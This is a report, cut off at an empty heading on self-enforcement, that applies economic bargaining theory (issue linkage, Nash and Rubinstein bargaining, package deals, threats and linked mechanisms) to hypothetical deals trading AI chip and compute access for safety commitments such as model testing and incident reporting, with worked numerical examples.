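# Issue linkage in bargaining: tying AI safety standards to trade and compute-access deals

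## What issue linkage means and what states can trade in AI

Issue linkage means bargaining over or enforcing two or more matters together, so that the outcome on one depends on the other. Suppose one state controls the supply of advanced AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run large AI models, and another state wants to buy them. The exporter agrees to license the sale of 100,000 chips. In return, the importer passes a law requiring any company that trains a large model on its territory to test the model before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user build a biological weapon. Neither state would have agreed to its part of the deal without the other's.

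The tariff preferences that rich economies grant to developing countries, described by Conconi (2018) in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, are an older arrangement of the same kind. The European Union can withdraw them from a country that violates the international conventions on forced labour. It gives extra preferences to vulnerable countries that accept monitoring and ratify a list of conventions on human rights, labour and the environment. An export licence for chips has a similar legal form, since the government that grants it can also withdraw it.

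Economists usually explain linkage with an idea, going back to Ronald Coase, that parties can bargain their way to an efficient outcome regardless of who holds the legal rights at the start, as long as nothing restricts what they may exchange. Cash would be the simplest thing to exchange, but governments seldom settle disputes by paying each other, as Conconi (2001) points out in *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions*. A concession on a second issue can then take the place of a payment. However, negotiating gets harder as the number of issues and countries rises. Conconi's later survey uses that difficulty to explain why linkage is more common in regional trade agreements than in worldwide ones. The same reasoning suggests that two governments could settle a chips-for-safety bargain more easily than a global conference could, although the harms that safety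 tests are meant to prevent may well cross borders.

### Negotiation, enforcement and participation

Scholars define issue linkage in different ways. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, defines it as negotiating several issues simultaneously for joint settlement, a definition that excludes punishment. The economist Giovanni Maggi proposed a wider classification in 2016, which Conconi describes.

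*Negotiation linkage* means settling several issues in one bargain, or package deal, that the parties must accept or reject as a whole. Examples include the exchange of chip licences for a testing law and the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), in which members had to accept most of the agreements together. Leebron (2002), in *Linkages*, observes that many members would have stayed out of the services agreement if it had stood alone.

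*Enforcement linkage* means punishing a breach on one issue by withdrawing cooperation on another. For example, a treaty might require states to report serious AI accidents to each other. If one member concealed an accident, another could raise its tariff on that member's cars, even if nobody discussed cars when drafting the treaty.

*Participation linkage* means using benefits or sanctions on one issue to bring states into an agreement on another. For example, states with a common testing standard might sell chips freely to any country that signs up to it and require a licence for every shipment to other countries. This kind of linkage targets states that have not yet made a commitment they could break.

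A single agreement can combine these forms. The package deal in the opening example also has enforcement linkage if the contract lets the exporter stop deliveries when the importer neglects its tests. It has participation linkage as well if the exporter offers the same terms to any third country that adopts the tests. Evidence about one form does not carry over to the others. Poast's data on military alliances, for instance, are relevant to whether linked talks produce a signed agreement, but not to whether a threatened tariff makes a state comply afterwards.

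### Substantive and tactical linkage

Some issues affect each other whether or not anyone links them. Conconi (2001) divides these into substitutes and complements. Two policies are substitutes when a government can undo a promise on one by adjusting the other. For example, a state that lowers its tariffs can still keep foreign goods out with product regulations, so an agreement on tariffs alone achieves less than it appears to. A limit on chip sales is similarly weak if the buyer can remotely rent identical chips in a foreign data centre. Two policies are complements when a promise on one has no effect without a matching change in the other. For example, a ceiling on the size of training runs does little for a foreign government that cannot check it.

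In other cases, only bargaining power connects the issues. A beef tariff has no bearing on whether a language model is dangerous, so a government that offers to cut the tariff in return for safety tests creates the connection itself. Leebron reports that the political scientist Kenneth Oye distinguished between pointing to an existing connection and constructing a new one. These are usually called substantive linkage and tactical linkage, respectively. In *Why Collaborate?*, Haas (1980) credits Oye with an early discussion of both.

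The link between chip exports and model safety is mostly substantive. Developers use the chips to train models, so a promise to test models matters more to the exporter the more chips it sells. In bargaining theory, the two issues are not separable, because the outcome on one changes the value of the other. The exporter therefore has a reason to care about testing that would outlast the negotiation, which a link to a beef tariff would not give it. However, Haas argued that changes in knowledge lead governments to redefine what counts as an issue and what belongs with it, so the line between substantive and tactical links can move. If researchers learned to build dangerous models with few chips, bulk chip sales would be a weaker indicator of danger, and a condition attached to those sales would look more tactical than it does now.

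### Joint gains and the disagreement point

A deal produces joint gains when it leaves at least one party better off and none worse off than it would be without the deal. What each party gets if the talks fail is its disagreement point. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 a rule for dividing the gains, now called the Nash bargaining solution. It selects, from all the outcomes that both parties prefer to failure, the one that maximises the product

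(*u*_E − *d*_E) × (*u*_I − *d*_I),

where *u*_E and *u*_I are the payoffs of exporter and importer under the deal and *d*_E and *d*_I are their payoffs without it.

Take a single issue. A chip sale creates 10 units of value, and the price decides how the two states divide them. If both get nothing when the talks fail, the solution is 5 units each, because 5 × 5 = 25 is larger than 6 × 4 = 24 or any other product. Now let the exporter have a second customer, whose order is worth 4 units to it. If *x* is the exporter's share, the product becomes (*x* − 4) × (10 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 7. The exporter receives 7 and the importer 3, so that each gains 3 over its disagreement point. In general the exporter's share in this example is

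*x* = (10 + *d*_E − *d*_I) / 2,

provided that the two disagreement points together come to less than 10. Each unit of improvement in a party's alternative is thus worth half a unit at the table, even if the party never uses the alternative. The rule takes for granted that both sides know the payoffs and will keep to the deal, and governments can often count on neither. With several issues on the table the total can itself grow, because the parties may rank the issues differently and trade what they value less for what they value more.

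A party can also change the disagreement point by making a threat. Suppose the importer already buys chips, and the trade is worth 5 units to it. The exporter then announces that it will stop selling unless the importer adopts safety tests, which would lower the importer's net benefit to 3. Agreeing would leave the importer 3 units better off than losing the trade, but 2 units worse off than it was before the threat.

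Oye distinguished linkages of this sort that are extortion from those that are exchange. On his definition, as Leebron summarises it, linkage is extortion when the party insisting on it would do better by cooperating on the first issue regardless of what the other party does on the second. An exporter that profits from chip sales with or without tests, and threatens to forgo the profit, meets this definition. The definition excludes an exporter that believes untested models endanger its own people and so would rather make no sale than an unconditional one. Leebron adds that the distinction is less clear when the parties are also bargaining over how to divide a surplus, and that it depends on their preferences and on which status quo one starts from. Anyone claiming that a chips-for-safety deal benefits both sides therefore has to specify whether the comparison is with existing trade or with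 the situation after a threat.

### What each side can offer

Compute access, the ability to buy advanced AI chips or rent them through data centres and cloud services, is the most discussed concession a state could offer in return for an AI safety commitment. Such a commitment is a promise to test, limit, secure or report on AI systems in order to reduce serious harm. The table lists the wider range of concessions and the feature of each that matters most once the deal is signed.

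| Concession | What the state promises | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Economic side** | | |
| Tariffs | Lower duties on the partner's goods | The state can raise them again |
| Chip licences | Permission to export chips of a given grade and number | The exporter can stop new shipments but cannot easily recover old ones |
| Cloud access | Permission to rent computing power held elsewhere | The provider can cut off a customer at once |
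| Investment | Money or approval for data centres and factories | The investor cannot take back a finished building |
| Critical minerals | Supply of the raw materials that chipmakers need | The supplier can halt deliveries, though buyers may hold stocks |
| **Safety side** | | |
| Testing | Checks for dangerous abilities before release | The partner must trust the tester or repeat the tests |
| Incident reporting | Notice of serious failures and misuse | Silence may mean safety or concealment |
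| Security | Protection of trained models against theft | A single lapse can be permanent, since a thief can copy the files |
| Training limits | A ceiling on the computing power used to train one model | The partner needs a measure of the computing power used |
| Inspection | Access for outsiders to sites or records | The host can delay or refuse entry |

These differences affect the order in which the parties should carry out their commitments. An exporter that ships all its chips in the first month loses most of its leverage to insist on tests in the second year, while one that rents out the same computing power through the cloud keeps that leverage. The importer, in turn, risks rewriting its laws and then losing the service.

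International trade law restricts the use of tariffs in such bargains. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty at the core of the WTO, has a principle of non-discrimination. Tariff preferences for developing countries needed a special exemption, which members adopted in 1979. A tariff cut offered to one country alone as a reward for testing AI models would need a comparable legal basis, such as a regional trade agreement. The treaty leaves more room for trade restrictions. As Conconi notes, it lets a government impose the trade measures it considers necessary for its "essential security interests" in wartime or another international emergency. States know that such rules reduce their leverage. According to Leebron, the United States opposed China's entry into the GATT and later the WTO for years partly because China's membership would prevent the United States from tying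 trade to human rights and Taiwan.

The parties must also agree which safety duties are important enough to carry a penalty. Leebron saw this difficulty in proposals to link trade with human rights. Even governments that have signed the same human rights treaties would probably disagree about which rights are fundamental enough to write into trade rules. They can avoid that question while the two subjects are kept separate. Governments have less agreed text to start from on AI safety, and it is not obvious whether a country should lose access to chips for filing an incident report late.

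### Why advanced chips give a few states leverage

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of this leverage. It compares computing power with the other technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which people can easily copy and share. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can keep them from a particular buyer. Training a leading model often takes thousands of chips in a large data centre that uses a great deal of power, and outsiders can detect such a site. Computing power is also easy to measure, so a treaty can state a limit as a number. A few firms dominate the design of the chips, their fabrication, and the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, so a government with legal authority over one of those firms can affect buyers all over the world.

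Chips will remain physical objects, but their supply may not stay as concentrated as it was in early 2024, because controls give excluded buyers a motive to change the market. Sastry and colleagues themselves list smuggling, evasion and "decoupling", the building of a separate supply chain, among the risks of governing AI through chips. They also mention better algorithms, which get more out of each chip, and specialised models that are dangerous despite needing little computing power. Chip access therefore gives the most leverage over a state that wants to train or run large models soon and has no comparable second supplier, and the argument gives little reason to expect the same leverage over a state that can wait.

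### Safety, diversion and commercial terms

Reports of chip deals often mention "conditions" or "safeguards" without specifying what they protect. A deal for a data centre with 50,000 imported chips could include three kinds of terms. A condition on *the safety of AI models* concerns what people build and run there, such as whether the developer tests a model before release or reports accidents. A condition against *chip diversion* concerns where the chips are and who uses them, and forbids the operator from reselling them or renting them to a barred customer. *Commercial terms* set who pays whom, through a share of revenue or a promise to invest in the exporter's economy or buy other goods.

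An operator can comply with the rules on diversion, with every chip in its rack and every customer on the approved list, while one of those customers trains a dangerous model that nobody has tested. A developer that tests all its models might still pass chips on to a third country. Security measures cause most of the confusion between diversion rules and safety standards, because the same guards and access controls may protect chips against theft and trained models against copying. The two differ in what an inspector would check: serial numbers and customer lists for diversion, test results and accident reports for safety. Most of the chip deals that governments had made up to late 2026 concern investment, revenue or supply-chain security, so they are not evidence that states can obtain safety standards in exchange for chips.

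Even a safety clause may not be legally binding. Conconi reports a comparison of 14 EU trade agreements with 14 US ones. The EU agreements contained almost four times as many provisions on subjects outside the WTO's mandate, but many of these were not legally enforceable. In trade agreements generally, rules on investment and intellectual property are usually enforceable, while rules on labour and the environment usually are not. Conconi suggests that lobbying by multinational firms may help explain this pattern, but concedes that nobody has tested the idea systematically. If AI deals follow the same pattern, states will be able to enforce the commercial terms but not the safety terms.

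### Who counts as stronger or weaker

The stronger party in such a bargain is the one that can more easily do without a deal. Its strength depends on how much it needs what the other side offers and how good its alternatives are. Size matters only if it affects these. In the 10-unit example, an importer that finds a second supplier worth 2 units raises its own share by 1 unit, without any growth in its army or economy. A small, rich state with cheap electricity and two competing suppliers may get better terms than a populous one with a single supplier and an urgent programme to build its own models.

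In a guide to trade negotiations, UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, advises negotiators to know their best alternative to an agreement and treats power as a matter of preparation as well as resources. Feinberg (2003), in *The Political Economy of United States' Free Trade Arrangements*, traced American leverage to differences in market power and in how much the issue mattered to each side. He also found that the seemingly weaker partner had often proposed the talks. A state may thus seek a bargain in which it expects the smaller share, if having no agreement would be worse. The same state can be strong on one issue and weak on another. A country that depends on foreign chips may control a mineral that the chipmakers cannot replace, and may prefer to trade the mineral for chips rather than change its AI laws.

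## How bargaining models divide the gains from a package deal

Adding a second issue can enlarge the total that two parties divide without benefiting both of them. The economists Ignatius Horstmann, James Markusen and Jack Robles built a simple model of who gains when governments add a subject such as pollution or foreign investment to trade talks. They found that, under a wide range of conditions, both countries do better with a package deal than with separate talks. The exceptions depend on how much an issue harms the party that dislikes it and on the order in which the parties take up the issues.

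### The two-issue model

Two parties bargain over two surpluses, where a surplus is the benefit available from agreeing on one issue. The original model concerns trade. This report applies it to AI by treating the first party as an importer whose favoured issue is access to chips, and the second as an exporter whose favoured issue is safety standards. The numbers in the examples below are hypothetical.

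Access has size *s* and standards have size 1. The importer receives a share *x* of the access surplus, and the exporter receives a share *y* of the standards surplus. Their payoffs are

*U*_I = *b*₁*sx* + (1 − *y*) − *c*₂

*U*_E = *b*₂*y* + *s*(1 − *x*) − *c*₁.

The numbers *b*₁ and *b*₂, both greater than 1, measure how much more each party values its favoured issue than the other one. Each party bears the loss on the issue it values less. The exporter's loss from providing access is *c*₁, which might include the risk that chips end up with a hostile buyer. The importer's loss from adopting standards is *c*₂, which includes burdens such as building a testing laboratory and delaying the release of new models.

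A share of 1 in access means the importer gets the chips on exactly the terms it wants. If the share is smaller, the exporter keeps part of the value, for example by charging a higher price or limiting the quantity. A share of 1 in standards means the exporter gets exactly the testing rules it wants, and a smaller share leaves the importer with exemptions or control over the inspectors.

The parties bargain by alternating offers, as in Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model. One party makes an offer, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes a counteroffer. Each rejection delays the deal, which multiplies the value of a later agreement by *δ*, a number slightly less than 1. If two parties divide one unit, the first to make an offer gets 1/(1 + *δ*). With *δ* = 0.9, the first party gets about 0.53 and the second about 0.47. As *δ* approaches 1, the advantage of going first disappears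 and the division approaches the Nash bargaining solution. The payoffs below are all limits as *δ* approaches 1, and both parties get zero if they never agree.

Horstmann and his colleagues compare different ways of organising the talks. In *linked* talks, every offer is a package deal on both issues. In *separate* talks, the parties negotiate the two issues separately but at the same time. Neither side can make its offer on chips depend on the talks on standards, and each agreement takes effect regardless of the other. In *sequential* talks, the parties reach an agreement on one issue and carry it out before they start negotiating the next.

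### When both sides gain

The table gives four cases, with the importer's payoff first in each pair.

| Case | Size of access (*s*) | Preference (*b*₁ = *b*₂) | Exporter's cost (*c*₁) | Importer's cost (*c*₂) | Separate talks | Package deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (1, 1) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | (0, 0) | (1.8, 1.8) |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.325, 0.65) |
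| D | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | (2, 2) | (3, 3) |

In case A, separate talks on access give the importer a quarter of the surplus, which it values at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The exporter keeps three quarters but bears a cost of 0.5, so it gains 0.25. This division is wasteful because the exporter recovers its cost by keeping surplus that the importer values three times as much. The talks on standards reverse these gains, giving the exporter 0.75 and the importer 0.25, so each side gains 1 in total. In the package deal, the importer takes all of the access surplus and the exporter takes all of the standards surplus. Each receives 3 and bears a cost of 0.5, for a net gain of 2.5.

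The gain in case A comes from comparative interest, the difference in how the two parties rank the issues. If both preference numbers were 1 instead of 3, each party would get 0.5 from either separate talks or the package, so linking would achieve nothing. Horstmann and his colleagues compare this with David Ricardo's theory of trade, in which countries gain by exchanging what they produce relatively cheaply. A chips-for-safety deal between two governments that both care mainly about chips would produce little of this gain, however large the sums involved.

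In Case B, each side loses more from its own concession. Even if the exporter kept the entire access surplus, it would gain 1 and lose 1.2, so it refuses a deal on chips alone. The importer refuses a deal on standards alone for the same reason, and separate talks produce nothing. In the package, each side loses 1.2 on one issue and gains 3 on the other, for a net gain of 1.8. A government can therefore be wrong to keep an issue off the agenda just because it expects to lose on it.

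A more detailed simulation by the same economists gives a similar result. It models a large country and a country a tenth of its size. Both have tariffs of 50%, and pollution drifts from the small country to the large one. Abolishing the tariffs would reduce the large country's welfare by 0.77% and raise the small country's by 21.27%. Controlling the pollution would raise the large country's welfare by 10% and reduce the small country's by 7.5%. If the two agreements were negotiated separately, each country would veto one, so neither would pass. A package of both would raise welfare by 9.23% in the large country and 13.77% in the small one. These are percentages of each country's own welfare, so the small country does not necessarily gain more in absolute terms.

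Horstmann and his colleagues suggest that the negotiations over the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) worked this way. The United States wanted strict rules on services and investment, while Canada preferred to discuss only goods. They guess that the talks would have failed if Canada and Mexico had refused to include services and investment, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

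### When one side gains nothing or loses

A package deal can increase the total payoff without benefiting both parties. Suppose there are no costs and both preference numbers are 3, but access is four times as large as standards. Separate talks split each issue in half, which gives the importer 6.5 and the exporter 3.5. In the package, the exporter gets all of the standards surplus, worth 3, and an eighth of the access surplus, worth 0.5. Its payoff is still 3.5, while the importer's rises to 10.5.

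The exporter comes out even because its half of the large issue was already worth more to it than the other half of the small one. It gives up most of its access surplus in return for complete control of standards. To gain one more unit, it would have to keep access worth three units to the importer, a trade-off the Nash solution does not favour. Contrary to intuition, the importer's larger stake does not by itself weaken its position, because in this model both parties are equally patient and lose nothing relative to the status quo if the talks fail.

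In case C, the importer is worse off with a package than without one. Access is small (*s* = 0.5) and places little burden on the exporter, whereas standards place a burden of 1.3 on the importer, more than the whole standards surplus is worth to it. In separate talks, the importer refuses to discuss standards and settles only access, which gives the importer 0.4 and the exporter 0.2.

In the package, the importer takes all of the access surplus, and the parties bargain over *y*, the exporter's share of standards. The importer's payoff is 0.7 − *y* and the exporter's is 2*y* − 0.1. The product of these payoffs is largest at *y* = 0.375, so the importer gets 0.325 and the exporter gets 0.65. Compared with separate talks, the importer loses 0.075 and the exporter gains 0.45.

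The importer loses because it can no longer refuse standards alone. In separate talks, it could leave the standards negotiation unfinished forever and still receive its chips. Refusing standards in linked talks also delays the chips, so the refusal is no longer credible. With the other numbers unchanged, the importer would be indifferent between the two procedures if the cost were 1.15, and would prefer the package at any lower cost.

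Some packages in case C could suit both sides. At *y* = 0.3 the importer would get 0.4, as much as in separate talks, and the exporter would get 0.5, far more than 0.2. The importer ends up below 0.4 because it gets nothing if the package collapses. If the two governments agree in advance to fall back on the access-only deal, the disagreement points become 0.4 and 0.2, and the Nash solution gives the importer 0.475 and the exporter 0.35. Both sides gain over separate talks, though the exporter gains less than it would with the harsher fallback. An importer with costly standards to adopt should therefore consider what happens after a breakdown as carefully as the terms of the package.

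### The order of the agenda

Governments often settle one subject and leave another for later. Case D shows how much the order can matter, even when neither issue has any cost:

| Procedure | Importer | Exporter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate talks | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Package deal | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Access first, then standards | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Standards first, then access | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 |

When the parties negotiate access first, they have already carried out that deal by the time they negotiate standards, so they split the standards surplus equally. The importer values its half at 0.5 and the exporter values its half at 1.5.

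During the earlier talks on access, both parties know that they will later split the standards surplus evenly, and every delay on access also delays the talks on standards. Delay hurts the exporter more, because it expects 1.5 from the standards talks and the importer expects only 0.5. If the importer gets a share *x* of access, the product of the two total payoffs is (3*x* + 0.5) × (2.5 − *x*). This product rises from 4 at *x* = 0.5 to 5.25 at *x* = 1, so the importer gets the whole access surplus as well as half of the standards surplus.

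The importer would not have won that half in a package deal, because holding out for better terms on standards would have delayed its chips. Once it has the chips, it loses little by holding out. The exporter gets 1.5, less than the 2 it would get from separate talks. Settling standards first would swap the payoffs, so each party prefers to begin with the issue it cares about most. Either order also yields a smaller total than the package, because half of the second surplus goes to the party that values it less.

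The exporter can avoid this without negotiating everything at once. The parties can sign the access agreement first and still get the same outcome as in the package deal, provided that the agreement takes effect only after they have agreed on standards and the two issues are not of very different sizes. For example, the governments could sign a chip licence in March that becomes valid when they conclude a testing agreement in November.

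The order of talks can stop mattering when standards are costly to the importer. If standards cost the importer at least as much as their surplus is worth to it, the parties will never agree on standards alone, so starting with access gives the same result as separate talks. The importer in case C would therefore be happy to start with access and promise to discuss standards later, since the later talks would not produce an agreement.

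Horstmann and his colleagues think that the order of talks may explain why many developing countries prefer to postpone environmental agreements until after free trade agreements. They do not explain who chooses the order, but suggest that the parties may bargain over it or that existing institutions may fix it. This gap is significant because the 2-unit difference between the two sequences in case D is as large as a party's entire payoff from separate talks.

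Copeland (2000), in *Trade and environment*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He considered governments negotiating over both trade and global pollution. Countries that import pollution-intensive goods, such as steel, have a reason to link the two negotiations, while countries that export them have a reason to secure a binding free-trade commitment first. Conconi explains that free trade commits the exporting country to polluting more, because it will produce more for foreign customers. This gives it a better threat point in the pollution talks, because their failure would now be worse for everyone else.

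For example, suppose a pollution agreement is worth 10 units to the two countries together, and both get zero without it. Each then takes 5. If earlier free trade means that the steel-importing country would lose 2 without a pollution agreement, its disagreement point becomes −2 and its share falls to (10 − 2)/2 = 4, while the steel-exporting country gets 6. In case D, by contrast, the first agreement does not affect the value of the second issue, and the order matters only because it changes which side is hurt by delay.

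Both effects would favour a chip importer that gets access before standards are agreed. The importer would lose less by delaying the talks on standards, and if the chips raised the risk, the exporter would have more to fear from a failure to agree. A promise to "discuss safety later" is therefore likely to be worth less to the exporter than it sounds.

### Threats and alternative suppliers

So far, both parties have been able to return to the status quo if they fail to agree. A threat makes failure worse than the status quo. Suppose again that a deal creates 10 units of value, which the parties can transfer freely through the price of chips. If neither side would gain or lose anything when talks fail, each gets 5 units from a deal.

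The exporter then announces that it will cut off existing supplies for as long as there is no agreement. The cut-off would cost the importer 4 units, because its data centres would fall behind, and would cost the exporter 1 unit in lost sales. If the threat is credible, the disagreement points are −4 and −1. The importer's share becomes

(10 − 4 + 1) / 2 = 3.5,

and the exporter's share is 6.5. The total is still 10, so the threat has simply moved 1.5 units from one side to the other.

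The division depends on the difference between the two losses. If each side lost 4 units from a cut-off, the division would still be 5 and 5. The division also returns to 5 and 5 if the importer can buy comparable chips elsewhere and so loses only 1 unit from a cut-off, because both disagreement points are then −1. It is enough for the exporter to believe that the importer could switch.

The threat has to be credible because the calculation assumes that the cut-off happens automatically while the parties disagree. If the exporter has to decide whether to impose it, the importer can point out that the exporter would be giving up 5 units in order to lose 1. A government can make the threat more believable by writing the cut-off into law or by putting an agency in charge that does not care about lost sales. It can also carry out the threat once, accepting some loss, to show that it is serious.

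According to *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026), economic research on the use of trade and finance for political ends starts from the observation that bargaining power depends on the outside option, which governments can manipulate along with the value of the deal. A government can therefore pressure a partner by making refusal more painful or agreement more attractive. These are easy to confuse in practice, since an exporter may describe ending a cut-off as a reward.

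Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, attribute a dominant country's power to its ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships. Suppose that the exporter in the ten-unit example also threatens to shut the importer out of its cloud services, which would cost the importer another 3 units and the exporter another 1. The importer's disagreement point falls to −7 and the exporter's to −2, which reduces the importer's share from 3.5 to 2.5. Adding a threat benefits the exporter as long as carrying it out would hurt the importer more than the exporter.

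Using such threats may weaken them over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes an international regime with access to the best chips as both carrot and stick, concedes that controls encourage states to find ways around them, including by building their own supply chains. If these efforts reduce the importer's loss from 4 units to 1, the exporter again gets 5 units. An exporter that uses its leverage for a small commercial concession today could therefore have less left for a safety agreement later. How quickly that happens depends on how long it takes to develop a comparable chip industry, which the bargaining formula cannot predict.

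### How strength on one issue affects the other

In the threat example, the parties divide a single sum of ten units. Leroux and Marrouch (2011), in *Bargaining with Linked Disagreement Points*, ask what should happen when each party's disagreement point differs between two issues. Most earlier work on multi-issue bargaining set these points to zero, which hides the possibility that a party's strength on trade affects the result on another issue.

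One approach is to state conditions (axioms) that a reasonable division should satisfy and work out which divisions satisfy them, rather than model offers and counteroffers. One condition is that if the ratio of the parties' disagreement payoffs is the same on both issues, they should divide both issues in that ratio. Another is neutrality between issues, which means that one party's gain over its disagreement payoff, divided by the other party's gain, should be the same on both. The division should also stay the same if the parties reach it in several steps, and small changes in the disagreement payoffs should not cause sudden jumps in the division. Finally, a party should never receive less in total because its disagreement payoff has improved.

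Many divisions pass these tests. Leroux and Marrouch single out one they call the balanced compromise solution. It adds up each party's disagreement payoffs over both issues and divides the remaining value in proportion to these sums.

Suppose that access is worth 10 units and standards are worth 8. Without a deal on access, the importer would get 1 and the exporter would get 3. Without a deal on standards, each would get 1. The sums are 2 for the importer and 4 for the exporter, so the exporter receives two thirds of what remains on each issue:

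| Issue | Total value | Importer without a deal | Exporter without a deal | Importer with the deal | Exporter with the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 10 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Standards | 8 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The two parties have equal alternatives on standards, so separate bargaining would presumably give them 4 units each. The exporter gets 5 instead, because its strength on access affects the division of both issues. Across both issues, the importer gets 6 and the exporter 12. Under the Nash solution, they would have shared the gains on each issue equally, leaving the importer with 8 and the exporter with 10.

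Leroux and Marrouch illustrate this with the 2003 to 2006 dispute over genetically modified organisms, in which the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the European Union. They write that the dispute ended in favour of the three exporters and attribute this to the exporters' negotiating power over trade. A single dispute is weak evidence, since the exporters might also have had the better legal case.

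There are two reasons for caution in applying the balanced compromise to AI. First, it is a recommendation derived from axioms, not a prediction of what negotiators do, and someone who thinks past strength should not justify a larger share will reject the first axiom. Second, Leroux and Marrouch measure both parties' payoffs on the same scale and assume each unit is worth the same to both. Linkage in their model therefore cannot create gains from comparative interest and affects only how the parties divide the value, whereas in cases A and B it also creates value. A real package would probably create value and also affect how it is divided, so an importer could gain from the exchange of concessions but lose part of that gain because the exporter is stronger on chips.

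### Private information and many linked decisions

In all these examples, both parties know how much the other values each issue. Governments usually lack this information, and they have good reason to mislead each other. An importer might exaggerate the cost of testing to get more chips in return, and an exporter might exaggerate its fear of untested models.

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) gives an example with a buyer and a seller. The seller values an object at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and the buyer values it at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, with all values equally likely. Each knows only its own value. Ideally they would trade whenever the buyer values the object more, at a price halfway between the two values.

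A seller whose true value is 0.5 can claim it is 0.7. If the buyer's value is 0.8, the lie raises the price from 0.65 to 0.75. But if the buyer's value is 0.6, it prevents a sale that would have benefited both. A 1983 result by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite implies that no procedure can completely solve this problem if both parties must be willing to take part.

Jackson and Sonnenschein propose linking many such decisions and fixing how often each party must report each value. With 100 objects, the seller must report each of the five values exactly 20 times. It can still claim that a worthless object is valuable, but then it must report a low value for something else. A seller that swaps reports this way risks keeping objects it doesn't want and selling valuable ones cheaply. It does best by reporting as truthfully as the limits allow.

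The same method can reveal how strongly people feel. If two voters disagree on two questions, a simple majority vote ends in a tie on both, and asking the voters how much they care would lead them to exaggerate. Asking each voter which question matters more gives them no reason to exaggerate, and lets them trade a loss on the question they care about less for a win on the other. This resembles the exchange of concessions in case A, except that the parties learn each other's priorities through the procedure instead of knowing them from the start.

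As the number of linked decisions grows, the loss from private information approaches zero. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that this holds for every equilibrium of their procedure and requires no payments between the parties. The budget forces some false reports, because a seller's true values will rarely fall into five equal groups. With *K* decisions, the proportion of forced lies is of the order of 1/√*K*, or roughly a tenth for 100 decisions and a hundredth for 10,000, though the exact proportion depends on the problem. *A note on linked bargaining* presents a more refined procedure for buyers and sellers, in which the loss shrinks exponentially. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, found that one of the original bounds on lying was too tight. The theorem holds with a looser bound, and the proportion of lies still approaches zero.

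States might also want to leave a deal when they are unlucky. In Jackson and Sonnenschein's example, a seller that happens to value all 500 of its objects at 0.7 or more would lose by following the procedure. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore let each party withdraw after seeing the results, but only from all of the decisions together. Letting a party cancel individual decisions is a separate problem, because it could then cancel exactly the ones that went against it.

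This theorem concerns many independent copies of the same decision, so it does not support a grand bargain on AI that links one chip agreement to one testing law, which are two different decisions. A closer match would be a batch of 200 similar licence applications, of which the importer may mark only 50 as urgent. Spreading the decisions over several years also works in principle if the parties are patient, because parties who heavily discount future decisions have little reason to report honestly today.

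The theorem also requires that the decisions do not affect each other and that the frequency of each value is known in advance. Licence applications might not meet the first condition, since one military crisis could make all of them urgent at once. Each party's value must also depend only on its own information, but safety testing is often about things the importer knows about its models that would change the exporter's assessment of the danger. In such cases, the procedure may have other equilibria in which the parties are far from truthful.

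### Separable issues and unitary states

The model of Horstmann and his colleagues also requires separable issues, which they acknowledge is a strong restriction. To satisfy it in their pollution example, they had to assume that cleanup uses goods in the same proportions as ordinary consumption, so that more cleanup does not change prices. They are less concerned about their other simplification, that each party's gains and losses are linear, because the results also hold for nonlinear gains and losses as long as the parties continue to rank the issues differently.

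Chips and safety standards are hardly separable, because the more chips the exporter sells, the more interest it has in testing. The standards surplus should therefore increase with *x*, but the table of cases fixes it at 1. Cases A and B still show why an exchange can help, but their payoffs would change, and it is not obvious which side would benefit. Copeland's model is a better guide to the order of talks here, because in that model the first agreement affects the stakes of the second.

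Treating each state as a single decision-maker also hides conflicts within it. In case A, the importer gains 3 from access and loses 0.5 from standards. If data-centre operators receive the 3 units and AI developers bear the 0.5 loss, the developers have reason to lobby against the deal and may persuade the legislature to reject it, despite the national gain of 2.5. The government could compensate them, but it would have to find the money and persuade them that the payments would continue. The exporter is similarly divided between chip companies that want sales and security officials who worry about where the chips go.

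Domestic divisions can sometimes make agreement easier. Conconi cites the political scientist Robert Putnam, who argued that package deals give negotiators many more strategic options. A minister might win over a reluctant legislature by including something its members want. Conconi also mentions her work with Carlo Perroni, which shows that conditions attached to tariff preferences can make a developing country's trade policy more credible when its government has trouble keeping promises at home. By analogy, a government that wants to regulate its AI developers but expects to give in to them might welcome an outside condition. Its cost *c*₂ would then be lower than its public complaints suggest, but the exporter could not easily tell.

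Finally, the parties in these models carry out whatever they sign. In the model by Horstmann and his colleagues, each agreement takes effect as soon as the other side accepts it. Two states would have to rely on repeated dealings and the threat of retaliation to enforce a deal, so the table shows the payoffs a package could deliver if both sides kept to it.

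## How models treat punishment, participation and outsiders

No court can force governments to carry out a package deal. The WTO can rule that a member has broken its commitments, but the injured member has to impose any trade sanctions itself. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning each party must do better by keeping its promises than by breaking them and accepting the punishment.

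### The self-enforcement condition

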